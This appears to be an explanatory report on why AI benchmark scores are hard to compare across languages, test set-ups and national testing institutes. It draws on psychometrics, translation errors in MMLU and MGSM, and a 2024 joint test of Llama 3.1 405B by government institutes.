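# Comparability of AI capability scores across languages, test suites and national testing regimes

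## What has to hold before two AI scores can be compared

An AI capability score summarises how well an AI model did on a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or simulated cyberattacks. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and government bodies in the United States, China and Europe now produce their own. Two scores are comparable if the same number represents the same level of the same ability, whoever ran the test and in whatever language. Educational testers and survey researchers have worked on this problem for decades because they compare people who read different versions of a question. Much of the vocabulary below comes from their work.

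Suppose two states each announce that their best model scores 80% in science. State A gave its model 500 multiple-choice questions in English, with four options each and one attempt. State B gave its model 300 open questions in its own language, let it search the web, allowed five attempts, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. Blind guessing would score about 25% on State A's test. If the model guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, the share k of questions it knew satisfies k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.80, so k is about 73%. The correction to State B's score may be much larger. If all the questions are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds with probability p on one attempt solves 1 − (1 − p)⁵ of the questions, so it can score 80% with p of only about 28%. Real attempts at the same question tend to fail together, so the single-attempt rate would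 lie between 28% and 80%, but the published score isn't enough to work out where.

Governments have practical reasons to want better figures than these. Two governments that wanted to agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities would need a shared way of telling when a model had reached it. Governments may also want to learn about a rival's progress. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who argued that safety talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*Urgent*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, The Straits Times reported (*US and China should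 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Sharing methods falls well short of sharing results. By the start of December 2026 no government was publicly reported to have formally declared its models' scores to a rival, though governments could have exchanged some in confidence.

### The parts of a score

A model's name rarely identifies the exact system that was tested. Developers update models without changing their names, and a tester who downloads a model may run a compressed copy to save memory. For example, Kumar (2026) audited ten open models in *Lost in Translation* using 4-bit copies, which store each of a model's internal numbers in fewer bits than the original release does. A hosted version may also have filters that the downloaded one lacks.

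The items in a test, meaning its individual questions or tasks, are a sample from a much larger set that the tester could have used, and testers often sample carelessly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (fixed sets of items with a rule for scoring them) and found that 12.3% took their items exclusively from readily available datasets. It gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam. Because pupils sit AIME without calculators, its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is poor evidence that a model can solve problems with large numbers.

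Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, settings and computing budget that a tester uses to get a model to perform its best. State B's web search and five attempts are part of elicitation. Small choices matter too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed the results.

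The scorer is the rule, person or AI model that decides whether an answer counts. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer and 17.1% on a language model as judge. About a fifth required a set output format, which a model can get wrong even when the substance of its answer is right. Differences between languages make this problem worse. For example, if the stored answer is "3.5", an exact-match rule will reject the correct German answer "3,5" unless the rule allows for decimal commas.

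Finally, both scores must combine marks into a single figure in the same way. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in English, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, so a simple average favours models that are good at law. If one model gets 90% in chemistry and 60% in law, and another gets 60% and 70%, the second leads by 68.5% to 64.4% when every question in these two subjects counts equally. The first leads by 75% to 65% when the two subjects count equally. Neither weighting is wrong, but two governments that weight differently can rank the same models in opposite orders from identical answers.

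Even when all five parts are fixed, a score from a finite test is somewhat uncertain. For a score of 80%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points either way on 300 items and about 3.5 points on 500. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

### What the items measure

A construct is the ability or property that a test is meant to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about that construct. For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Bean and colleagues identify the construct as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as answering the problems, and the metric as exact match. Each of these can be flawed independently of the others. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 78.2% had a definition of what was being measured, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 53.4%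 of all the benchmarks had some evidence of validity. Staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, also complain that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, contrasts the claim that a model has "mathematical reasoning" with what a benchmark usually establishes, the model's accuracy on a particular set of maths problems.

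A correlation between many models' scores on two national tests is weak evidence that the tests measure the same construct, though checking for one is a sensible first step. A valid test should correlate with other tests of the same ability and much less with tests of different abilities. But language models' scores correlate across nearly all tests, because larger models tend to do better at everything. When Kearns fitted a standard factor model (a statistical method for finding the few abilities behind many scores) to results from a public leaderboard, the dominant "ability" was largely a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that accounted for size separately fitted the data better and predicted results on unseen tests more accurately. A science test from one country and a law test from another could therefore rank language models almost alike without having much in common.

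Contamination also damages validity. If test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data, the model can reproduce memorised answers. Suppose 100 of the 500 questions given to State A's model were in its training data, and it got all 100 right. It then needed only 300 of the remaining 400, or 75%, to score 80% overall. Contamination is unlikely to affect two countries' models equally, since a model trained heavily on Chinese web pages is more likely to have been trained on Chinese exam papers with their answer keys. CAISI still lists how to measure this overlap as an open question.

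A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. On a 300-item test, scores of 97% and 99% differ by six questions, and a few errors in the answer key could account for that gap. If two states' models both score 99%, the test is too easy to show whether the models are equally able.

### A ladder of comparability

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with testing, treats an observed score as a function of an ability that nobody can observe directly. In its simplest form:

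x = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how many points x rises when ability rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score at zero on the ability scale, and the error is everything else that affected the score. For items marked right or wrong, item response theory replaces the straight line with a curve. Measurement invariance means that this relation is the same in every group or language. Sühr and colleagues take the formal definition from the psychometrician Meredith: F(x | ability, group) = F(x | ability). Among test-takers of equal ability, the distribution of scores does not depend on the group.

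Researchers usually test that condition one level at a time. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of European survey data, sets out the levels in order. Configural invariance requires that the same items measure the construct in each group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. The scheme has no separate level for ranking, but the table includes a row for it because ranking is what people most often want from AI scores.

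| What the versions share | Level of invariance | Condition | Comparison it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Configural | The same items reflect the same ability | None between the numbers themselves |
| Ranking | None of its own | More ability means a higher expected score in each version | The order of models that all took one version |
| Unit | Metric | Equal loadings | The size of gains and gaps |
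| Zero point | Scalar | Equal loadings and intercepts | Levels: 80% here against 80% there |

In this invented example of the rows, ability runs from 0 to 10. The English version of a test has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 5, while the Chinese version has an intercept of 20 and a loading of 8. A score of 80 then means an ability of 6 in English and 7.5 in Chinese. Each version still ranks its own test-takers correctly, but a gain of 10 points is two units of ability in English and only 1.25 in Chinese, so the two states cannot compare their progress over a year. If both versions instead have a loading of 5, with intercepts of 50 and 40, ten points mean two units in both languages and progress is comparable. A score of 80 still means an ability of 6 in one language and 8 in the other, so the scores themselves can be compared only if the intercepts match as well. *The latent structure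 of depressive symptoms*, a psychiatric study that applied the same steps to patient groups, accordingly treats the scalar level as the minimum for comparing averages.

The tests used by States A and B have no items in common, so there are no loadings or intercepts to set equal and no level of measurement invariance can be tested. Putting their results on one scale would require shared items or models that have taken both tests.

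### Items that change difficulty in translation

When two versions share their items, the scalar level usually fails because of individual items. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group, or in one language version, than in another at equal ability. For example, a translator might put the question "A recipe needs three quarts of milk. How many pints is that?" into Chinese without changing the units. Suppose 100 models have the same ability in both languages, judging by the rest of the test, but 70 answer this question correctly in English and only 45 in Chinese. The 25-point gap comes from the item, presumably because Chinese text rarely mentions quarts and pints. If 20 items in a 100-item test behave like this one, the Chinese average drops by 5 points even though ability is unchanged.

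Real translated tests contain many items whose difficulty differs between languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave just over a hundred open models translations of two English tests, MGSM (school arithmetic) in 11 languages and Global MMLU in seven. They aligned each language's scale with the English one using the quarter of items whose difficulty rank changed least between languages, then checked the remaining items. On average, 48.3% of the arithmetic items and 31.8% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly in difficulty. The chance of a correct answer on those items changed by roughly 38 percentage points.

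The ranking of models held up much better. When Dhar and colleagues picked half the items by their difficulty in one language, the models' order on that half agreed closely with their order on the full test in another language, with median rank correlations of 0.95 for arithmetic and 0.88 for MMLU (1 would be the identical order). This is encouraging for comparing ranks, but it doesn't help with comparing the scores themselves. The models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that governments care about. Frontier models with similar abilities are also harder to rank than a group whose abilities vary widely.

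This method cannot detect a translation that makes every item harder by the same amount. It first removes any difference in overall difficulty between the languages, then looks for items that are still unusually hard or easy in one of them. A uniform increase in difficulty would leave no such items, and the result would look exactly as if the models were less able in that language. Telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the test.

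A small change in an average score can hide larger changes in the scores on individual items. Kumar translated items that measure whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences into seven languages, and found that all ten models had a lower average preference in every one of them than in English. The models' preferences on the translated items were about as far from neutral as in English, but they followed a different pattern and partly cancelled out, so an auditor who concluded from the average that the models are fairer in Hindi would be misled. A model's score on an English item predicted its score on the translated item only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23, against 0.48 when the item was merely reworded in English. Kumar also points out a problem with units. Models read text in fragments known as tokens, and languages split into tokens differently, so scores built on the probability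 of each token are never in quite the same unit in two languages.

### Capability, safeguards and compliance

Testers measure more than ability, as Kumar's stereotype measure shows. Together, the testing regimes of the United States, China and the European Union produce capability scores, safeguard scores and pass/fail compliance results, and news reports tend to compare these as if they all measured the same thing.

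A capability score measures what a model can do when the tester tries hard to get the best out of it. A safeguard score measures how reliably the model, or the filters around it, refuses harmful requests or withstands attempts to get past the refusal. A tester who makes too little effort will therefore underestimate the model's capability and overestimate its safeguards. For example, a tester who makes 1,000 harmful requests in plain wording might record 98% refusals, while one who keeps rephrasing the refused requests might record 60% for the same model. Refusals can also lower a capability score. If a model refuses half the questions on a test of dangerous chemistry, its score will be low, even though anyone who can remove the safeguard may be able to get the knowledge from it.

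A compliance result uses a pass mark to turn a score into a pass or a fail. A model that refuses 96% of a set of harmful requests passes under a rule that requires 95% and fails under one that requires 98%. Under the first rule, it gets the same result as a model that refuses 99.9%. A foreign government told only that the model passed would need the test items, the scorer and the pass mark to determine whether it would have passed under that government's own rules.

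## Three government institutes test the same model, 2024

In October and November 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, on the same public benchmarks. On one benchmark, the institutes' scores for the model differed by more than nine points. All three belonged to the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which was about to hold its first meeting in San Francisco and wanted a trial run of joint testing. The network published the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

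Because the model and the questions were the same, the differences had to come from how each institute ran the model, prompted it and marked its answers. The teams met weekly and wrote down their settings so they could compare them. They used Inspect, which the UK institute had built, and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. These software platforms send the questions to the model, log its replies and apply the scoring rule.

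All three institutes ran GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and SQuAD 2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Only the US institute ran MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. The Network knew that models had probably saturated GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0, but it wanted to learn how to run a test jointly and didn't need a new finding about Llama.

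| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 at first, 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

### Parsing and token limits on GSM8K

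All three institutes put eight worked examples in front of each GSM8K problem and asked the model to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the US score. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software picks the final answer out of the model's reply (parsing) and the length at which it cuts a reply off (the token limit). After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

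The answer parser and the token limit can each cause correct work to be marked wrong. In one GSM8K problem, a man writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. A common kind of parser compares the last number in the reply with the stored answer. If the model replies "He writes 624 pages, or 12 a week for 52 weeks", the parser picks out 52 and marks the reply wrong. If the token limit cuts off a longer reply at "so he writes 12 pages a week", the parser picks out 12 and marks that wrong too. The overall score counts both replies the same way as mistakes in arithmetic.

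The Network's report does not split Singapore's 6.3 points between the two causes. Earlier in 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) had described both faults in a widely used testing program. The program's default limit of 256 tokens, roughly 200 words, stopped some models before they had finished reasoning, so the researchers raised it to 1,000. Its parser sometimes rejected "24.0" when the stored answer was 24. When people extracted the answers instead, Claude 3 Opus rose from 80.2% to 95.5% on GSM8K and Llama 3 70B rose from 89.6% to 91.7%, which moved Claude from nine points behind Llama to four points ahead.

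Newer models still lose marks this way. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 open models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and compared rule-based scoring with the verdicts of a large language model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The rules gave the wrong verdict on 5.6% of GSM8K answers, an error rate about the size of Singapore's correction. Across five maths tests, replies that the parser couldn't read lowered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's score by 29 points and the 8-billion-parameter model's by less than one. Testers can't fix this by adding the same amount to every score, because the loss depends on how each model writes its replies.

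After the debugging, the UK's score was still 1.6 points below the American one, a difference of about 21 of the 1,319 problems. The UK institute apparently used different worked examples, which may account for some of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues changed only the examples in the prompt, scores moved noticeably.

### Prompting on SQuAD 2.0

Answers in SQuAD 2.0 are phrases, so the scorer gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the stored answer, and recall is the share of the stored answer's words that the model produced. The F1 score combines them:

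F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the stored answer is "1937" and the model writes "It dates from 1937", recall is 1, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4, even though the answer is right. On a question with no answer in the passage, the model gets 1 for abstaining and 0 for anything else. The public development set in *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) has 11,873 questions, and 5,945 of them have no answer, so about half of the total score depends on abstaining correctly.

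A prompt can raise this score a lot without improving the model's reading comprehension. For example, a tester might tell the model to copy the shortest phrase that answers the question from the passage, and to write a set word if there is no answer. If such an instruction raised the rate of correct abstention by 19 percentage points and changed nothing else, the F1 score would rise by about 9.4 points, which is the whole gap between the UK and US scores.

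Singapore and the UK both used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, but Singapore included four worked examples, and the model scored 4.2 points higher in its test than in the UK's. The US institute gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions for this benchmark. The model scored 9.4 points higher there than in the UK test. Because the US institute changed both the reasoning and the instructions, these results don't show how much each contributed. A further run with step-by-step reasoning and basic instructions would have separated their effects.

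Fitting the prompt to the quirks of particular questions while refining it could explain very little of the American lead. Even if the US institute had tried 20 equally good prompts on these same 11,873 questions and kept the best, luck would have added less than a point to its score.

The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed because the institutes deliberately varied their prompts to see how much prompting mattered. The spread on GSM8K came mostly from a bug, and the transcript shows that the model wrote 624 and the parser missed it. Transcripts cannot settle whether a tester should give four examples or none. For a government that wants to know what people get from a plain request, a score like the UK's 73.3 is more relevant. The American 82.7 is closer to what the model can do with expert prompting, though it may still be too low. The Network suggested reporting the distribution of scores across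 prompting strategies, which here would mean giving a range of 73 to 83 and describing each set-up.

### What the error bars leave out

The error bars in the table are far smaller than these differences. When each answer is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). OpenAI's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists 1,319 test questions, which gives standard errors of 0.5 points for a score of 96.4% and 0.6 points for 94.8%, exactly as published. The SQuAD error bars also fit this formula with 11,873 questions. Each "±" is therefore almost certainly one standard error, and the usual 95% margin would be about twice as wide.

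Error bars of this kind cover only the choice of questions. A change of parser, prompt or laboratory is a separate source of error, so *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, ISED, treats systematic errors from the scoring method separately from confidence intervals. On SQuAD 2.0, the gap between the US and the UK is about 19 times its standard error of 0.5, so the choice of questions can't explain it. Singapore's first GSM8K score would have had a standard error of 0.8 points, and debugging changed it by 6.3 points. Using a hundred times as many questions would have reduced the standard error to 0.08 without correcting the score.

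Three institutes are too few to show how much laboratories usually differ, and on SQuAD 2.0 they differed on purpose. Other comparisons suggest that large gaps are common, though their causes have changed. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites an older Llama model that scored 63.7% on MMLU with one testing program and 48.8% with another. Recent reasoning models seem less sensitive to wording on simple tests. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research group Epoch AI reports scores from 74% to 80% when it varied the prompts and randomness settings for an open OpenAI model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Epoch AI treats that spread as statistically insignificant, which is right because the standard error with so few questions is about three points.

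Token limits still cause problems. According to Epoch AI, the larger version of that OpenAI model needs more than 32,000 tokens per reply for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some companies that host open models cut replies off earlier than they advertise. Scores for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, also depend on the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. Changing that software shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, by up to 11%, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15%.

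Published records rarely contain enough detail to find such causes afterwards. Batzner and colleagues collected results for more than 22,000 models and found 31 different reporting formats. When they gave each format equal weight, only 23% of records on average included the token limit. They also reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from a public leaderboard and compared their scores with the leaderboard's, question by question. On one benchmark, the leaderboard had stored empty replies from a model and scored them zero, but the model gave real answers in the rerun. On another, a change in the data software had selected a different set of questions under the same benchmark name.

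### The Network's guidance

In December 2025 the Network was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to take in measurement and evaluation, and the UK government took over as its coordinator. The following February, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which its members agreed, several of which address problems that occurred, or nearly occurred, in the pilot. Members agreed that evaluators should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, check transcripts for faults, include uncertainty estimates, and decide in advance whether they want to measure best-case performance or performance in ordinary use. The five open questions included how flexible a report template should be and how much evaluators should share about tests of dangerous abilities. The second question matters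 a great deal for joint debugging, because three governments can safely exchange every transcript from a school maths test, but transcripts from a test of weapons knowledge may include information they want to keep from spreading.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's longer guide for organisations that run automated tests. It distinguishes comparability in scoring from comparability in generation, meaning the prompts and settings that produce the answers. Scoring should always be comparable, using the same criteria, marking guides and graders, but how much to standardise generation depends on the purpose. Testers should hold everything constant to find out whether a prompt suits one model better than another, but may need to prompt models differently to find out what each can do,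 since a prompt that works badly for one model is poor evidence of its ability.

The rule would have addressed only the parsing half of the GSM8K problem. Parsing is part of scoring, so the three institutes would have had to agree on one parser, but the token limit is part of generation, where the rule allows differences. A limit that cuts off the model's reasoning is unsuitable for measuring best performance, and it suits a test of ordinary use only if real users face the same limit. To judge this, a tester must first notice that replies were cut off. The guide's debugging advice is more useful here: to start with small runs, read the transcripts of failed items, and investigate any result far from the developer's published score.

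On SQuAD 2.0, all three scores would be acceptable under the rule as long as each institute stated its purpose. The differences between them would then measure the effect of prompting. Comparison is harder when two governments each test their own model and aim for its best performance. Both would be following the rule, but if one spent weeks on its prompts and the other an afternoon, a gap of nine points could reflect only the difference in effort. The guide asks evaluators to record every round of changes and its effect on the score, which would at least let an outsider see how much effort each side had made.

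Using the same scorer is also not enough if it penalises some ways of writing. In tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, rule-based scoring was right about only 72.3% of SQuAD 2.0 answers. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 lost almost 29 points across four reading tests despite following the required format nearly every time, largely because it wrote long answers. Two institutes using such a scorer could get different results if only one told the model to be brief. The guide recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a sample of answers, which for reading tests seems at least as important as sharing the scorer.

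Some of the advice makes scores less precise. To avoid fitting prompts to the test, the guide suggests refining them on 70–80% of the items and reporting results on the remaining 20–30%. With GSM8K, a 20% share would leave 264 problems and more than double the standard error. The guide calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items matters more.

The guide covers automated capability tests, mostly in question-and-answer form. It leaves out safeguard tests, most problems specific to testing agents, and the interpretation of results. A government therefore can't use it to judge how large a gap between two institutes' scores must be to be meaningful. Agents are the next priority, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

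China is not one of the Network's ten members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese membership looks unlikely while one of the US's stated aims in the group is to "counter authoritarian influence" (NIST, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, 2026). Chinese testers can still read and follow the guide. However, the US and Singapore had already agreed on the same model, questions and worked examples in 2024, but their scores differed by 6.5 points, and they found the cause only by exchanging code and logs.

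## MMLU, an English exam translated into many languages

Only the US institute ran MMMLU in the 2024 trial, so the three governments could not compare results on a test in other languages. The English original, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, compiled in 2020 from English-language material that included American exams. Developers who want to show that a model works in other languages often use a benchmark like MMMLU, which translates an English test without changing its content.

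Translating an exam, instead of writing a new one for each language, gives every language the same questions, so a tester can compare a model's answers question by question. But if a model scores 6 points lower in Chinese than in English, it may be just as able in both languages, and the translated questions or the software that reads the answers may have caused the gap.

### How the translations were made

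In 2023, researchers used ChatGPT to produce an early and widely used translation of MMLU into 26 languages. OpenAI released MMMLU the following year in 14 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. *Testing AI Performance in Multiple Languages* (Makaryan, 2024) reports that OpenAI used professional human translators.

At least some of MMMLU doesn't read like human translation. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that its Hindi-speaking co-authors found ungrammatical constructions in the Hindi version and thought it looked like old machine translation. They then voted on three versions of 50 questions without knowing which was which. A fresh translation by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 45% of the votes and Gemini's edit of the MMMLU text won 38%, which leaves 17% for the original. This was a small vote in one language, but it suggests that testers should check a "human-translated"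 label before relying on it.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) covers 42 languages, including English. Paid professionals corrected Google Translate's output in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers worked on another 11 languages, but they edited an average of 362 questions in each, so most of the text in those languages is still machine output. Ten more languages, including Chinese, came from MMMLU, and the remaining 16 are pure machine translation. Reviewers changed 36.9% of the questions they checked. A gap between a model's Chinese and Czech scores on Global MMLU may therefore partly reflect a difference in translation method.

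MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages and is based on MMLU-Pro, a harder English version with up to ten options per question. Language models translated the questions, and experts reviewed the translations. The European Commission's translation department is also working with a network of university translation courses to adapt MMLU into 11 European languages. *Building a European Multilingual Evaluation Dataset* (2026) describes the project, in which master's students do the translating and revising.

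### Mistranslated questions

Some translation errors make a question impossible to answer. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from EU20, a set of five English tests translated into 20 European languages with the program DeepL. In one MMLU item, the model has to decide whether the narrator does something morally wrong in each of two short stories. In Slovenian, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" both read "Ni napačno, ni napačno" ("not wrong, not wrong"). If either option is the correct answer, a model that has judged both stories correctly can still only guess between the two.

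Mistranslated technical terms are subtler errors. In one law question, the estates of two dead people sue a company. An estate in this sense is the legal entity that acts for the dead person, but the Romanian translation uses "averea", which means wealth or property, neither of which can sue. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024) describes another mistranslation, in a question about English landscape painters. Microsoft's Azure Translator turned the correct answer, John Constable, into "Juan Alguacil", treating his surname as the word for an officer of the law, and GPT-4 chose Joshua Reynolds instead.

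Gender errors in translation can make a question harder or easier. An English medical question describes a 14-year-old boy who is embarrassed because he has grown breasts. The French version later calls him "cette patiente", a female patient, which hides that the patient is male, the fact that makes the symptom unusual. Plaza and colleagues also found Spanish questions worded in the feminine whose options were masculine, and the reverse. A model can pick the correct option without knowing the subject if only that option agrees with the question in gender, but it can be led to a wrong answer if the correct option is the only one that disagrees.

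Plaza and colleagues estimated how much such errors matter by testing GPT-4 on 1,194 questions from three MMLU subjects, in English and in Azure's Spanish translation. The model got 69 questions right in English and wrong in Spanish. After two experts reviewed these and corrected the faulty translations, it answered 34 of the 69 correctly. Some of the 34 may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. Their totals also imply that the model got another 21 questions wrong in English and right in Spanish, but the experts reviewed only the Spanish failures. Correcting only the failures leaves in place the translations that made questions easier, and so underestimates the true gap between the languages.

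Thellmann and colleagues avoided this problem by checking items that models had answered correctly as well as those they had missed. They compared eight models' answers on the English and translated versions of MMLU and two other tests, and used GPT-5.2 to mark translation errors. For 63% of the answers, it found at least one error in the translated item. A model was 6.8 percentage points less likely to answer such an item correctly, after allowing for whether it had solved the English original. Averaged over all items, that is a loss of about 0.63 × 6.8 = 4.3 points. This is a correlation, and questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons. Removing the estimated effect of the errors barely changed the order of the models, which fits Dhar and colleagues' finding about rankings.

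The loss in scores is probably much larger in some languages. The raters in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) judged fewer than 10% of a sample of machine-translated Icelandic MMLU items to be valid, although the sample was small and the raters' agreement was questionable.

Better translations don't always raise scores. Singh and colleagues found that on culturally sensitive questions in French, models generally did better with human translations than with machine ones. In Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better with the machine translations, probably because much of the Yoruba text in their training data was itself machine-translated. Switching to better Yoruba translations could therefore lower a model's score even if its ability hadn't changed.

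### The corrected maths test

A maths test should be easier to translate than a law exam, since the answer is the same number in every language. *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022) introduced MGSM, which consists of the first 250 test problems from GSM8K, the school maths test from the 2024 trial, translated into ten languages. According to the paper, the translators were paid native speakers who signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation.

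Despite these precautions, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and only 80.0% in French when Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google ran the test for *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025). They found faults both in the questions and in the code that reads the answers. A German translator had left out the "not" in "How many girls are not in the girl scout?". In another problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of that, and the German wording means "each additional glass". Sixteen glasses therefore cost 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64 in English and 5 + 15 × 3 = $50 in German, so a model that understood the German perfectly would be marked wrong.

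The answer-reading code, which came from a widely used page on the data-science site Kaggle, was written for English number formats. It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. When a model answered in French, the code read "2.000", meaning 2,000, as 2, and "12,00", meaning 12 dollars, as 1200. Some models answering in Bengali used Bengali numerals, which the code didn't convert. Changing only the code raised the Bengali score of Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 45.2% to 86.4%.

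Correcting both faults reduced GPT-5's gap between English and French from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, or three questions. The table gives the gaps for four models, calculated from the published scores. A negative number means the model did better in Chinese than in English.

| Model | Average gap between English and the ten other languages: original → corrected | Gap between English and Chinese: original → corrected |
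|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4 → 0.4 points | 3.6 → −0.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5 → 0.5 points | 5.6 → 0.4 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.2 → 2.3 points | 4.0 → 0.4 points |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.6 → 6.8 points | 8.8 → 7.6 points |

The average gap shrank by more than 90% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by about two thirds for DeepSeek V3, and by about a third for the small Gemma model. The new code changed no model's score in Chinese, so the improvement there came entirely from corrected questions. Some large gaps remained. For example, OpenAI's small open model, GPT OSS 20B, still scored 81.2% in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English.

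GPT-5's Spanish results show how to split a score gap between languages into its causes. The model initially scored 97.6% in English and 92.0% in Spanish, a difference of 5.6 points, or 14 questions.

1. With the new code and the old questions, Spanish rose to 95.6% and English stayed where it was. The gap fell to 2.0 points, so extraction errors account for 3.6 points, or nine questions.
2. With corrected questions as well, Spanish rose to 98.8% and English to 99.6%. The gap fell to 0.8 points, so faulty questions account for 1.2 points, or three questions.
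3. The remaining 0.8 points, or two questions, are the most that could come from a difference in ability.

The second step raised the Spanish score by 3.2 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.2, because some of the faults were in the English originals and had lowered both scores. The order of the steps also matters a little, since correcting the questions first would attribute 1.6 points of the gap to faulty questions and 3.2 to extraction. A difference of two questions in 250 could easily be chance, so these results give no good evidence that GPT-5 is worse at school maths in Spanish.

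Peter and colleagues' method of choosing corrections makes it harder to conclude that there is no gap at all. They looked for translated questions that most of the strong models failed, retranslated them with Gemini, and tried again if the models still failed. A correct translation that was harder for models in Telugu could also have been retranslated this way. The missing "not" shows that the test needed correcting, but the near-perfect scores afterwards are partly a result of the method. The leading models of 2025 have also saturated the corrected test, so newer models could differ between languages on harder maths without the difference showing up on MGSM.

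Contamination may distort the comparison in the other direction. The English problems have been public for years, and they have probably appeared in training data more often than the translations, which would widen the gap.

### Token counts

*Apples to Apples?* (2026), a study of comparing language models across languages, notes that the same content can take very different numbers of tokens in two languages, even with the same tokenizer. A limit on reply length, like the one that may have lowered Singapore's results on GSM8K, can therefore be stricter in one language than in another. Suppose a model needs 700 tokens to solve a problem in English and 1,300 to write the same solution in Telugu. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, its reply is cut off and it loses the mark only in Telugu. A tester can catch this by counting the cut-off replies in each language. Peter and colleagues ran every model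 with its default settings, so the gaps that remained would still include any such loss.

Tokens distort some scores more directly. Researchers sometimes measure how well a model predicts a text instead of marking its answers. The usual measure is perplexity, which depends on the average surprisal per token. Surprisal is higher for tokens the model rated less likely, so lower perplexity is better. If a sentence and its translation each have a total surprisal of 60 units, but the sentence has 20 tokens and the translation has 30, the averages are 3 and 2. The model then appears to be better at the second language only because its text is split into smaller pieces.

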